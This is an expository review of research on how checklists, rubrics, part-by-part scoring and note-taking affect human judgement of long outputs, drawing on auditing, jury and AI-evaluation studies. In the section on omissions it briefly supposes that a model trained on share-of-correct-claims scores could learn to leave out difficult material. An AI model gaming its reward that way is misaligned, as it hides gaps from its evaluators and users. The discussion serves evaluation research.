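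A checklist can also affect a judgement that it doesn't cover. *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* (van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2013) studied the lists that auditors use to confirm that a company's accounts contain all the required information. These lists don't cover whether the company's accounting methods are reasonable. In the study, 55 auditors from a large firm in the Netherlands received two cases of aggressive accounting, which stretches the rules without clearly breaking them. In the first case, the company used a loss on a patent to make the year's profit look smaller, and in the second, it used a construction contract to make the profit look larger. About half of the auditors went through a disclosure checklist first, with 14 items for the first case and 11 for the second.

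On an eleven-point scale of acceptability, auditors with a checklist gave the two methods average ratings of 6.22 and 5.78, while those without one gave both methods 4.21. The effect was larger when the instructions named the company's management as the client than when they named an independent audit committee. Van Rinsum and colleagues made the cases ambiguous on purpose, so the higher ratings are not strictly errors, but nothing on the checklist could justify them. Similarly, a rater who has just confirmed that the bus report has a summary, a method section and a list of sources may become more willing to accept its cost estimate.

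### Why a checklist can make people more lenient

One proposed explanation for these results is dilution, the tendency of irrelevant information to weaken the effect of relevant information on a judgement. Suppose an auditor rates a company's fraud risk as high because it pays its managers for meeting aggressive sales targets. Learning that the company has also cut one of its 11 holidays should not change the rating, but in experiments such ratings tend to move towards the middle. *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors’ Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier, 2017) traces the finding among auditors to a 1992 experiment by Hackenbrack. Later work found that managers and partners are less prone to dilution than less experienced auditors.

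Psychologists disagree about what causes dilution. Some think people judge how closely a company resembles a typical fraud, so any detail that doesn't fit makes the company look less typical, even if the detail is irrelevant to fraud. Others think participants try to use everything they read because they assume the experimenter wouldn't mention something irrelevant, in which case dilution would be mostly a product of the experiments. Eilifsen and colleagues favour the first explanation for auditors, who sort relevant from irrelevant evidence every day. They also found that dilution decreased, but did not disappear, when auditors worked with frequencies, such as 1 company in 100, instead of probabilities.

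Wood argued that a list of red flags makes dilution worse. Because the list describes a typical fraud, auditors may compare the company with that description and treat anything that doesn't match as a sign of honesty. She tested this on 140 auditors with about three years' experience, who read about a small textbook publisher. Some read about a high-risk version, with pay tied to aggressive sales goals and a board dominated by the chief executive's family, and others read about a low-risk version. Some auditors read only relevant facts, while others also read six irrelevant ones, such as the lost holiday. About half filled in a list of 19 red flags, marking each yes or no. All the auditors then rated the risk of fraud from 0 to 9.

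| Average fraud rating | No list | List of red flags |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk company, relevant facts only | 6.07 | 7.00 |
| High-risk company, irrelevant facts added | 6.60 | 6.50 |
| Low-risk company, relevant facts only | 5.61 | 5.58 |
| Low-risk company, irrelevant facts added | 5.37 | 4.82 |

The irrelevant facts lowered the ratings of auditors with the list by 0.63 points on average, and raised those of auditors without it by 0.15. Wood concludes that the list impaired judgement. The difference is just significant (p = 0.04) on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. On the usual two-sided test, p would be about 0.08. A good part of the difference comes from the auditors without a list, who rated the high-risk company higher when they read irrelevant facts, which the theory of dilution does not predict.

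The averages can also support a more favourable view of the list. When auditors had only relevant facts about the high-risk company, those with the list gave it a clearly higher rating (7.00 against 6.07). With irrelevant facts added, the two groups gave it nearly the same rating. So the irrelevant facts cancelled a benefit of the list but did not make the list harmful. The list users also rated the two companies further apart, by about 1.5 points on average compared with 0.8 for the others, although that difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.11). Dilution therefore can't fully explain the results of Pincus and of Asare and Wright, whose checklist users rated a fraudulent company lower than other auditors did. Dilution may have a larger effect in a real audit, or in a long AI report, where far more of the material is irrelevant.

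Wood's experiment is evidence against another explanation, that auditors find the missing warning signs reassuring. A fraudulent company may show only four of 19 red flags, so the auditor ticks "no" 15 times. If those answers were reassuring in themselves, the checklist should have lowered risk ratings even when all the facts were relevant. Instead, it raised them for the high-risk company and left them unchanged for the low-risk one.

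The disclosure checklists allow another test of this idea, because there the reassurance would come from finding the required information. The accounts contained everything that applied, but the auditors marked an average of between two and three items per list as missing. Van Rinsum and colleagues found that auditors who marked more items as missing were no stricter about the accounting methods, so the answers don't seem to have caused the leniency. Going through the checklist may still have caused it by making the auditors feel that they had examined the accounts properly. This would also fit the students who stopped early when they had a checklist.

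The list may also confine attention to the listed items, as Pincus herself suggested. She suggested that auditors with a questionnaire considered fewer relevant facts and gave equal attention to good, neutral and bad signs, while auditors without one concentrated on the bad signs. Plumlee and colleagues found some support for this. Their auditors later recognised evidence more reliably if they had recorded it. Those who wrote in their own words also recorded a higher share of fraud signs than those with a checklist, although this didn't change their ratings.

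Of these explanations, confined attention fits the most results. If a list draws attention to what is on it, it should help when it covers the decisive facts and do harm when it omits them. In Wood's high-risk company, both decisive facts matched items on the list, and the list raised the rating. The disclosure checklists had no items about accounting methods, and auditors who used them were more lenient about the methods. The real fraud that Asare and Wright used may have had signs that a standard list did not include. But none of these experiments tested the explanation directly by varying whether the decisive fact was on the list. Researchers could easily do this with AI outputs by seeding the same errors in a report and giving some raters a list that covers them and others a list that does not.

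### When a checklist is likely to help

A checklist seems safer for finding separate faults than for reaching an overall verdict. van Rinsum and colleagues cite an experiment by Bierstaker and Thibodeau (2006), in which auditors with a questionnaire identified more weaknesses in a company's internal controls, the procedures that guard against error and fraud. Every real weakness they identified counted as a success. A fraud rating also requires the auditor to decide how much each sign matters, because one "yes" may outweigh 18 "no" answers. A list of yes-or-no questions doesn't help with that decision.

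Wood suggests having a less experienced auditor fill in the list and a manager give the rating. She also suggests calculating the rating mechanically from the answers. This would remove the effect of irrelevant facts, but it would also ignore any serious problem not on the list. For AI outputs, one rater could use the list to record specific faults, and a more experienced rater could weigh them and give the verdict. Splitting the work this way would take more time, and nobody in these studies tested it.

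Specific items are probably better than general ones. Akinola and Osofisan, drawing on an earlier survey of inspection methods, criticise general questions, such as whether the document is correct, because they don't show the reader how to find the answer. They recommend precise questions that include a hint about how to check, in a checklist of no more than one page, or about 25 items. For the bus report, "Is the number of buses the same in the text, the cost table and the savings calculation?" is a better item than "Is the report consistent?" because it specifies what to compare and where. Items this specific usually have to be written for the task, which takes time and requires someone to foresee the likely errors.

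A single well-chosen instruction may be enough to help reviewers. In *Improving Experienced Auditors’ Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, 31 experienced auditors judged whether chief executives were being deceptive in their presentations to investors. Some first read that cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that often goes with deception, can show in a person's speech and help auditors detect the deception. Only the auditors who did not get this instruction were less accurate about fraudulent companies than about honest ones. Those who got it also described more warning signs in the fraudulent companies. Unlike the red-flag lists, the instruction gave auditors a reason to be suspicious and left them to find the signs using their own knowledge.

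How an aid organises its content also seems to matter. *Effects of Stories and Checklist Decision Aids* (Bierstaker, Downey and colleagues, 2018) compared a checklist with a fraud story, a one-page account of the key facts of a real case. Novices who read stories came to organise their knowledge of fraud more like experts than novices who read checklists did. In a second experiment, auditors who read stories made judgements closer to those of experts than auditors who used checklists did. A story connects the signs of fraud to each other and to a motive, while a checklist leaves the reader to make those connections. Bierstaker and colleagues reported in 2022 that one of the large audit firms had changed its fraud training because of these results.

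A checklist can be organised around how experts think about a problem. In *Designing Decision Aids to Promote the Development of Expertise*, accounting students used a decision aid whose layout followed the way experts organise their knowledge of fraud. Their risk ratings came closer to experts' ratings than those of students whose aid lacked this structure. Experts can be wrong, however, so closer agreement with them doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy. A company could give raters a checklist grouped by kind of error, along with a few short accounts of serious errors that earlier reviewers missed. These accounts would partly be a form of training, since they would change what raters know.

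Checklists usually cover errors that people have already found. Akinola and Osofisan point out that reviewers may then miss whole new classes of defects. This is a particular problem with AI outputs, because each new model may make different mistakes from the last. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues told their developers to report any defect they noticed, whether or not the list covered it. Raters need the same instruction and some time to read without the list. Any unlisted errors they find can be added to the next version.

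## Is a long answer better scored part by part?

A checklist usually leaves the final verdict to the rater, while part-by-part scoring combines many smaller verdicts into one. The scoring can be divided by piece of text or by criterion. To score by piece of text, a rater goes through the bus report sentence by sentence and marks each one right or wrong. To score by criterion, a rater reads the whole report and scores it against a rubric, with criteria such as whether the costs are complete and whether the recommendation follows from them.

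### Scoring sentence by sentence

Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LongEval*, made the case for scoring long summaries in small pieces. They found 44 papers in which people had evaluated such summaries, and in 37 of them the raters gave one judgement of the whole text. They then compared the two methods on 120 summaries of about 200 words each, some of science-fiction stories and some of biomedical articles. Three people judged how faithful each summary was, meaning whether the source supported its statements. With one method they rated the whole summary on a scale. With the other they marked each clause as supported or not, and the score was

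supported clauses / all clauses

Raters agreed more closely when they scored a summary clause by clause. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation of the three raters' scores for a summary averaged 14.0 with whole-summary ratings and 7.8 with clause scores. For the stories alone, it fell from 18.5 to 6.8. This comparison overstates the gain a little, because averaging many yes-or-no marks smooths out random slips, and scores that bunch near the top of the scale can't differ by much. The whole-summary ratings of the stories also came from an earlier study. The gain is probably real, though, because clause scores also gave steadier estimates of how well automatic measures correlate with human judgement, and a correlation doesn't depend on the scale. Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order.

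*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the benefit extends beyond faithfulness. The study used 100 questions that patients had asked on a health app, with three answers to each, one from physicians, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Six other physicians, recruited through a freelance platform, judged the answers, with three physicians rating each one. Each physician rated the same answers both as a whole and sentence by sentence, switching between the methods in blocks. For sentence scoring, they saw the full answer with one sentence highlighted, and rated up to six randomly chosen sentences. They judged correctness, relevance to the question, and whether the answer communicated risks.

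| | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on correctness (κ) | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Agreement on relevance (κ) | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Agreement on risks (κ) | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Mean time per answer | 239 seconds | 460 seconds |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.37 | 3.40 |
| Ease of following the instructions, from 1 to 5 | 3.05 | 2.56 |

When Bologna and colleagues converted each answer's sentence ratings into a single pass or fail, agreement was 0.88 for correctness, 0.29 for relevance and 0.27 for risks. This conversion preserved the improvement in agreement on correctness but removed most of the improvement on risks.

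The fall for relevance makes sense, because a sentence's relevance often depends on the sentences around it. A remark about kidney function looks out of place until the next sentence mentions a drug that strains the kidneys. The physicians said they could be more accurate when they rated each sentence, but that this was harder where context mattered. They found rating sentences more demanding but less frustrating.

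The rise for correctness may be smaller than it looks. This study calculates κ as if raters who guess would use all three ratings equally often, but nearly every sentence was correct, with average scores between 0.93 and 0.99 for the three sources of answers. Two raters who each marked a random 95% of sentences as correct would reach a κ of about 0.86, although they would pick out the same errors only by accident. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect how rarely a single sentence is wrong.

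Sentence scoring also changed which answers came out best. The physicians' answers averaged 0.78 for correctness when judged whole, below GPT-4 (0.92) and Llama (0.93). When judged sentence by sentence, they averaged 0.99, above GPT-4 (0.98) and Llama (0.93). The physicians had written the shortest answers, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length and polish for correctness. Raters may instead have marked the short answers down for leaving things out, which sentence ratings don't measure, and the trial doesn't separate these explanations. If the first is right, training on whole-answer ratings would introduce a serious bias, because it would reward models for writing more.

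These answers were all short, averaging between 106 and 170 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and three quarters had fewer than eight sentences. Scoring them sentence by sentence still took nearly twice as long, at more than a minute per sentence. At that pace, a rater would need over ten hours for a thirty-page report with 600 sentences.

### Scoring a sample of the sentences

Reviewers can save time by scoring only some of the text, which researchers call partial annotation. In the physicians' trial, rating three sentences took about as long as judging the whole answer, and the resulting ratings had a correlation above 0.8 with those based on six sentences. Krishna and colleagues found that scoring half of each summary's clauses ranked the summaries in a similar order to scoring every clause (Kendall's τ of 0.78 to 0.89), though the standard deviation between raters rose by 30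 to 40%.

These correlations are less impressive than they sound, because the sampled sentences also count toward the full average. Even if the ratings of an answer's sentences were unrelated, the average of three would correlate at about 0.7 with the average of all six.

Sampling works for comparing systems over many outputs, since an error missed in one answer will be offset by one caught in another, but it is a poor way to decide whether to accept a particular output. If one sentence in 40 is wrong, a sample of three sentences includes it 7.5% of the time, and a sample of 20 includes it half the time. If the defect is delocalised, like the two conflicting fleet sizes in the bus report, a sample of 20 includes both sentences only 24% of the time, and a rater who judges them one at a time may still not compare them. Krishna and colleagues warned that partial annotation may miss the problems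 in summaries with very few errors. They thought this mattered little in 2023, when models made many errors, but it matters more now that models make fewer.

### What the answer leaves out

A rater who marks a report sentence by sentence has no way to mark an omission. If the bus report leaves out the cost of charging stations, every sentence in it can still be true, and it would score 100%. A score based on the share of correct statements even rewards omission. A report with 18 correct claims out of 20 scores 90%, but it would score 100% if its author deleted the two wrong ones without replacing them. A model trained on such scores could learn to leave out anything difficult.

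This may be why the physicians agreed so little about risks. To judge whether an answer gives enough warning, a rater has to work out what it should have contained, and reading its sentences more closely doesn't help much. The pass-or-fail rule added to the problem. An answer passed on risks if any rated sentence mentioned a risk, so it could pass by mentioning a mild side effect even if it left out a dangerous one. Bologna and colleagues suggest trying a checklist of risks instead.

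Omissions are common in long work. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) compared summaries of long court cases by 12 models, most from 2025, with summaries by legal experts. For ten of the models, precision (the share of the model's details that matched the expert's) was at least 10 percentage points higher than recall (the share of the expert's details that the model included). The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 67% and a recall of 55%. Newer models probably do better on both, but a rater who checks only what is in the answer would still miss omissions, the more frequent kind of fault. To catch them, the rater needs a list of what the answer should include, which a rubric can provide.

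### Scoring long reports with a rubric

*ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics with human raters on "deep research" reports, very long outputs in which a model combines many web sources into an analysis. The raters saw two reports on the same question and chose the one with the better reasoning, or called a tie. They worked with no rubric, a general rubric of eight criteria, or a specific rubric that Claude had written after reading both reports. The specific rubric identified the passages to inspect and gave examples of good and bad reasoning for each criterion.

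| | No rubric | General rubric | Specific rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement corrected for chance (κ) | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Raw agreement between pairs of raters | 70% | 79% | 82% |

Raw agreement rose much less than κ. The two rows imply that the agreement expected by chance fell from about 53% without a rubric to 36% with the general one, presumably because raters spread their verdicts more evenly over the three options. If it had stayed at 53%, the general rubric would have brought κ to 0.55, which is still a clear improvement. The general rubric achieved most of the improvement, and writing a specific rubric for every pair takes much more work.

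Zhao and colleagues describe the rubric-guided comparisons as more accurate, but they measured only agreement. Their reference labels are the majority votes of raters who used the specific rubrics. If a model points three raters to the same passages, the raters will tend to agree even when the model has picked the wrong passages.

Raters agreed least on internal consistency, which covers contradictory figures and definitions. For this criterion, κ was 0.35 with the general rubric and 0.42 with the specific one, compared with at least 0.64 for each of the other seven criteria. Internal consistency was also the criterion that required raters to compare distant parts of the report. With a rubric, as with a checklist, raters still have to find those parts themselves.

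One small experiment measured accuracy and found that it depended heavily on who wrote the rubric. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had two people choose the better response in 100 pairs, once using rubrics written by human experts and once using rubrics written by Gemini. They chose correctly 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% with Gemini's, when guessing would give 50%. In one of the benchmark's cases, a user asked for a sexualised description of a celebrity. The model-written rubric checked whether the response supplied the requested details, so it favoured the response that complied over the one that refused.

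Zhang and colleagues had picked pairs that were easy to get wrong, for example because the worse response was longer or better formatted. The responses were mostly everyday chat, code and answers to science questions. Nobody judged them without a rubric, so the experiment doesn't show whether a bad rubric is worse than none. It does show that raters who have to follow a bad rubric will follow it even when it leads them to the wrong answer. This fits the evidence from auditing that people who judge from a list neglect what isn't on it.

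Checklists written by human experts also have gaps. Dou and colleagues used a 26-item list that experts had designed for summaries of legal cases, but 78% of the expert-written summaries contained facts that the list did not cover, with an average of 6.8 such facts. Raters who use a rubric therefore need room for unlisted points.

### Criteria that change during grading

Rubric writers also face the problem that people often don't know their own criteria until they have seen some outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this criteria drift. They watched nine industry practitioners use a tool for building automatic tests of a model's outputs. The practitioners checked lists of names that a model had extracted from 100 tweets, so the outputs were very short. Most of them set the criteria for the tests before marking a sample of the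 outputs good or bad.

Participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two people began by failing any output with an entry that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most entries were proper nouns. Others realized they had never decided whether "Nike" should count when the tweet said "#Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said.

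When a rater's standards drift, early and late grades are hard to compare. Holding to the original standard can also cause problems. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, only to stay consistent with earlier grades. That participant and two others had trouble keeping all their criteria in mind while giving a single verdict, and wanted the tool to ask about one criterion at a time.

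Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can settle the criteria completely before seeing outputs. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test of AI agents on open research problems, suggests that experts can come close. Its rubrics were completed before the scientists involved had seen any AI-written paper. When the scientists later reviewed such papers, the rubrics covered 94% to 97% of the major weaknesses they raised, depending on the method of averaging. The rubrics missed the most in the papers that drew the most criticism. One complaint they did not cover was that a paper failed to guide the reader through its findings.

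These results are compatible because a scientist who knows a problem well can say in advance what a solution must contain, while the practitioners were inventing standards for an unfamiliar task. Overall qualities, like the flow of a paper, are harder to foresee in either case. It seems sensible to write a draft rubric, try it on a varied sample of outputs, revise it, and then keep it fixed and regrade the sample. For a single output, like one bus report, the only material to practise on may be earlier reports of the same kind.

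### People choose the facts and a model finds them

A rubric can also consist of facts. For two decades, researchers who evaluate search engines have used "nuggets", small pieces of information that a good answer to a particular question should contain. An assessor checks each answer for each nugget, which reveals omissions. The method didn't spread because checking many answers by hand was expensive.

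Dietz, in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describes a prototype in which people choose which facts to look for and a model checks the answers for them. In her example, an expert reads answers about the avocado trade without seeing which system wrote each one. The expert highlights a passage about criminal groups in Mexico and notes why it matters. A model then rewrites the note as a question it can ask of every answer, and the expert can edit the wording. Before saving this question, called a nugget, the expert sees which answers match it, with quotations, and can tell whether the wording is too narrow or too broad. The expert also labels each nugget as something the answer must have, should have or avoid.

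The model isn't allowed to propose nuggets. Dietz worries that experts who see a machine's suggestion first will tend to approve it. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* argues that leaving experts to grade alone isn't a good alternative, because people are bad at expressing the quality of a long answer as one number. Choosing nuggets is more manageable for them, and anyone who disputes a score can trace it to a particular fact.

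The division of labour is plausible, but Dietz reports no trial of whether it makes evaluations more accurate. An expert who picks nuggets while reading answers may also not think of a fact that all the answers omit. Checking nuggets doesn't involve comparing parts of an answer with each other, so it would probably miss the contradictory fleet sizes. And a set of nuggets fits only one question, so writing it is worth the effort when a developer has hundreds of answers to the same question, but hardly ever when a city has a single report to check.

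### How strict is a rubric?

Adding criteria to a rubric can make it fail more good answers, even when each criterion looks reasonable by itself. Suppose an answer has to pass every check, and each check wrongly fails a good answer 5% of the time. If these mistakes are independent, ten checks pass 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of good answers. To pass 90% of good answers, each of the ten could be wrong only about 1% of the time.

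| Number of checks | Good answers that pass every check | Good answers that fail at most one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 98% |
| 10 | 60% | 91% |
| 20 | 36% | 74% |

Allowing one failed check lets most good answers pass, but it also lets in bad ones. An answer with a fatal flaw that only one of ten checks detects fails under the strict rule, but under the lenient rule it passes whenever the other nine checks make no mistake, which is 63% of the time. Averaging has a similar drawback. Krishna and colleagues weight every clause equally, so in the bus report a wrong fleet size would lower the score no more than a misspelt street name. A better rule would separate the checks that an answer must pass from those that only count towards its score, as Dietz's labels do. One of Shankar's participants asked for a similar distinction.

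Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured these effects in October 2026 in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*. Their judges were models, so the figures are evidence about models, not people. The judges graded reports on the security of simulated cloud systems whose flaws the researchers had planted. The main judge passed 96% of the correct reports when it used six hand-written checks, but only 4% when it used twelve checks written by another model. It rejected every flawed report with both sets of checks. The model-written checks often required things the task had not asked for, such as advice on how to fix a problem. Switching between three Claude models as judges changed the results by only a few points.

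Judges that gave a verdict without a rubric had the opposite problem. They passed every correct report, but also between 75% and 100% of the reports that had missed a security problem. Asgari and colleagues point out that these judges had no instruction to check for completeness. Asking a model to improve the rubric did not help either. After such revisions, judges using one hand-written rubric passed 6% of correct reports, down from 97%.

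The way a judge combines the checks also affects its verdicts. In one test, on texts that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to their sources, a judge passed 41% of the faithful texts when each had to succeed on all ten general checks. It passed 75% when it read the same ten checks as a single paragraph and gave one verdict. Essay graders sometimes give a single verdict too. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reproduces instructions that describe several features of a good school essay but ask for one score, based on the overall impression from a single reading.

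Other studies of model judges found little consistent benefit from dividing the judgement. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) gave checklists to eight models, but only when a model's repeated verdicts differed. The checklists significantly improved the choice between two responses in 20 of 48 combinations of model and checklist type, but never significantly improved scores for single responses. In the medical trial, sentence-by-sentence instructions helped the physicians agree with each other on correctness, but did not reliably bring GPT-4o's ratings closer to theirs.

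People may apply the same checks much less strictly than models do. *OCTAVE* (2026), a test in which models build browser games, compared the two on 241 requirements. The human players judged that the games met 76% of them, and the model judge 47%. Only one person judged each game, so it isn't clear who was right more often. The players left another 66 requirements undecided, about a fifth of the total, so people may not always be able to answer a yes-or-no check with a yes or no.

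None of these studies measured how often human raters wrongly fail good work when they use a long rubric. An employer can find out by giving raters some outputs known to be good and some with planted errors, then reporting the results for each group separately. A single accuracy figure can be high even when most good work fails. One rubric Asgari and colleagues tested caught 99% of flawed reports but passed only 6% of correct ones. On a test set in which nine out of ten reports are flawed, it would be right 89% of the time.

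## Do notes and summaries help people judge long material?

Checklists and rubrics list what raters should look for, but raters still have to remember what they find. Notes could help with that, but no published experiment seems to have tested whether people judge AI outputs better when they take notes. In the closest study involving AI, described in *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025), high-school students studied documents for a comprehension test three days later. Taking notes, with or without a chatbot, led to better results than only asking the chatbot questions. However, the test measured how well students remembered and understood the documents, which is a different task from finding faults in them.

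Experiments with mock jurors are closer to the task of rating long AI outputs. Like a rater, a juror takes in more than anyone can hold in mind, weighs conflicting claims and gives a verdict. But a juror hears each witness once, while a rater can stop, reread and search the text, so a rater needs notes less for remembering facts. If notes also help because writing them makes people think about the material, raters should benefit too.

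### What notes do for memory

*Effects of Notetaking on Verdicts and Evidence Processing in a Civil Trial* (ForsterLee, Horowitz and Bourgeois, 1994) tested whether notes help because people write them or because people can consult them later. In the study, 192 people listened to a two-hour audiotape of a case about a chemical company's liability for injuries to four plaintiffs. Some took notes and kept them while deciding, others took notes but could not consult them afterwards, and the rest took none. The note-takers recalled more of the relevant evidence, and it made almost no difference whether they still had their notes. The benefit therefore seems to have come from writing the notes rather than from looking at them.

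Jurors often don't know what to write down. Hope, Eales and Mirashi (2014), in *Assisting Jurors*, tested a notebook with headings that followed the course of the trial, such as the opening statements and each witness. Mock jurors who used it wrote down more legally relevant details than those with plain paper, and later answered questions about the trial more fully than those with plain paper or no notes. But all the note-takers had their notes while answering, so the headings may have helped them take in the evidence or may only have given them better notes to look at.

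*The Impact of Note Taking Style and Note Availability at Retrieval*, by Thorley, Baxter and Lorek, tested both kinds of notes, with and without access to them during recall. The 130 participants, mostly students, watched a 30-minute video of a murder trial that contained 210 separate facts. They joined one of five groups of 26 by choosing a day to attend, so assignment was not quite random. After the video, they wrote down everything they could remember, then marked 24 statements about the trial as true or false.

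| | Facts in notes | Facts recalled | True statements accepted | False statements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | – | 7% | 78% | 24% |
| Plain notes, taken away | 14% | 11% | 79% | 23% |
| Plain notes, kept | 16% | 12% | 78% | 21% |
| Structured notebook, taken away | 26% | 12% | 80% | 23% |
| Structured notebook, kept | 26% | 18% | 79% | 22% |

Taking notes improved recall even when the experimenters took the notes away, and letting people keep plain notes added almost nothing, as in the 1994 experiment. Letting them keep the structured notebook did improve recall further. However, they could copy from the notebook, so the 18% partly measures how complete their notes were.

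The last two columns matter more for raters. The false statements differed from the trial in a detail, for example by calling a .357 Magnum a .357 Colt. A rater who reads on page 17 of the bus report that the costs are for 204 buses has a similar task, checking whether that matches what came earlier. Notes made no measurable difference in these two columns, even for people who still had them. Thorley and colleagues suggest that a detailed statement jogs the memory by itself, so people without notes catch up. The notes also had large gaps. If a rater's notes cover a quarter of the claims in a report, most contradictions will involve an earlier claim that the notes leave out.

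Rereading notes seems to help people remember. Thorley (2016), in *Note Taking and Note Reviewing Enhance Jurors' Recall of Trial Information*, compared jurors who reviewed their notes with jurors who went over the trial in their heads, jurors who did an unrelated task, and jurors who had taken no notes. According to the University of Liverpool's press release, *Taking notes boosts memory of jurors, new study finds*, there were 144 participants, and the review lasted ten minutes. Jurors who took notes recalled more than those who didn't, and those who reviewed their notes recalled the most. Thorley also says in the release that better memory improves jurors' decisions, but this experiment tested only their memory.

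People who take more notes don't necessarily remember more. In *The Impact of Prior Trial Experience on Mock Jurors’ Note Taking* (2019), 60 students watched two trials a week apart and had their notes taken away after each. They wrote down an average of 48 correct facts during the second trial, up from 41 during the first. They recalled 37 facts from the second trial and 35 from the first, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

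### What notes do for the verdict

Better memory is useful to a rater only if it leads to better judgements. In the murder trial, note-taking had no significant effect on the verdict. About 46% of participants voted guilty, and average confidence was between 65% and 69% in every group. Yet 76% of the note-takers thought that their notes had helped them decide. The experiment could not have shown that notes improved judgement, though, because earlier viewers of the same video had split evenly and nobody can say which verdict was right.

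In a civil trial with several plaintiffs, a careful jury should award different amounts for injuries of different severity. The note-takers in the 1994 experiment distinguished better between the four plaintiffs, both in deciding the company's liability and in setting compensation. This doesn't prove that any particular sum was right, but it is a closer measure of good judgement than recall.

In *The effects of jury size, evidence complexity, and note taking*, Horowitz and Bordens (2002) assigned 567 people to juries of six or twelve. The juries watched a civil trial with either one plaintiff or four, and half of them took notes. Juries of six without notes awarded the most compensation when there were four plaintiffs, and the highest punitive damages. Juries of twelve deliberated longer, recalled more relevant evidence and relied less on irrelevant evidence. The experiment shows that notes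 can change a verdict, but not that they correct it, because a high award isn't necessarily a mistake. It also suggests that a larger group can make up for some of what each member forgets, which a rater working alone can't rely on.

Notes may work better alongside a summary written by someone else. *The cognitive effects of jury aids on decision‐making in complex civil litigation* (Forsterlee, Kent and Horowitz, 2005) tested both aids with 279 people in mock juries, who judged a case with several plaintiffs and several scientific experts. Some juries received written summaries of the experts' testimony, some could take notes, some had both aids and some had neither. Juries with both aids awarded more than the other juries to the most severely injured plaintiffs, but not to the less deserving ones. The summaries may have saved jurors from copying down technical evidence, so they could write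 about how the plaintiffs differed, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

So notes improved judgement most clearly when jurors had to keep several similar cases apart. A rater who ranks four AI-written reports on the same question has the same problem and could easily credit one report with another's argument. Someone deciding whether to accept a single report is more like a juror with one defendant, and notes had no measurable effect for those jurors. But this comparison rests on a few experiments, and the murder video was only a quarter as long as the 1994 tape.

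Notes could still matter for a single report if they preserve a decisive fact. Thorley and colleagues describe an experiment by Costabile and Klein in which the main evidence was a wiretapped confession to murder. Mock jurors who forgot the confession were less likely to convict. Similarly, a rater who forgets a stated limit on the bus budget could approve a plan that exceeds it.

### Which notes should a rater take?

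The jurors' notebook followed the order of the trial. A similar notebook for the bus report would have a heading for each chapter, so the fleet of 240 buses would appear under one heading and the fleet of 204 under another. A notebook arranged by subject would put them on the same line:

| Quantity | First value | Later values |
|---|---|---|
| Buses in the fleet | 240 (p. 4) | 204 (p. 17) |

This arrangement helps the rater compare claims as well as remember them. It works only if the rater knows by page 4 that the fleet size is worth recording, but most reports rely on a few recurring quantities and assumptions that an experienced reader can spot early. Recording everything would take too long. At 15 seconds each, writing down 40 claims takes ten minutes, half of the 20 that the *JudgmentBench* guide allows for an evaluation. Jury experiments provide little evidence about the time note-taking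 adds, because a trial runs at the same speed whether or not jurors write.

A running record probably helps more when a review takes days. Managers who rate their staff are an extreme case, since they judge months of work mostly from memory. A grant abstract on Grantome describes plans to extend laboratory research on memory aids for such ratings to a field study at Southwestern Bell Telephone. In 1996, DeNisi and Peters reported two field experiments in which some managers kept a structured diary of their employees' work or did a structured recall exercise before rating them. These managers remembered more, gave less generous ratings and distinguished more between employees. Nobody had a true score for the employees, so the ratings may have been more varied without being more accurate.

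A diary would suit an engineer who supervises an AI agent for a week, or a reviewer whose work is often interrupted. In the study by Gullstrand Heander and colleagues, some developers started again from the beginning after an interruption. A few lines on what they had already checked might have helped them.

### The evidence matrix

Intelligence analysts have a more demanding form of note-taking called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst writes the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method is meant to stop analysts from settling on one explanation and noticing only what supports it.

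The method has done poorly in tests. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared two groups of analysts from the same cohort, only one of which had just learned the method and used it. Both groups estimated the probabilities of several hypotheses. The group that used the method was better at judging how useful each piece of information was, but its final estimates were slightly less accurate and less consistent with each other. Both groups also tended to give an event a higher probability when its parts were listed separately, which is called the unpacking effect.

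The matrix can even point to the wrong answer when an analyst fills it in perfectly. Dhami et al. (2019) explain that its conclusions can differ from those of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, when some hypotheses were much likelier than others to begin with. Suppose a rater wonders why the cost table covers only 204 buses. Swapped digits are the likely cause, with a probability of 90%, and a deliberate choice to leave out 36 buses has the other 10%. The rater then finds a passage about 36 recently refurbished buses. If such a passage would appear in 20% of reports with swapped digits and 60% of reports with a deliberate choice, the probability of swapped digits is now

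(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 75%

Swapped digits are still three times as likely as a deliberate choice. But a matrix that counts the evidence against each explanation shows one mark against swapped digits and none against a deliberate choice, so it ranks the less likely explanation first.

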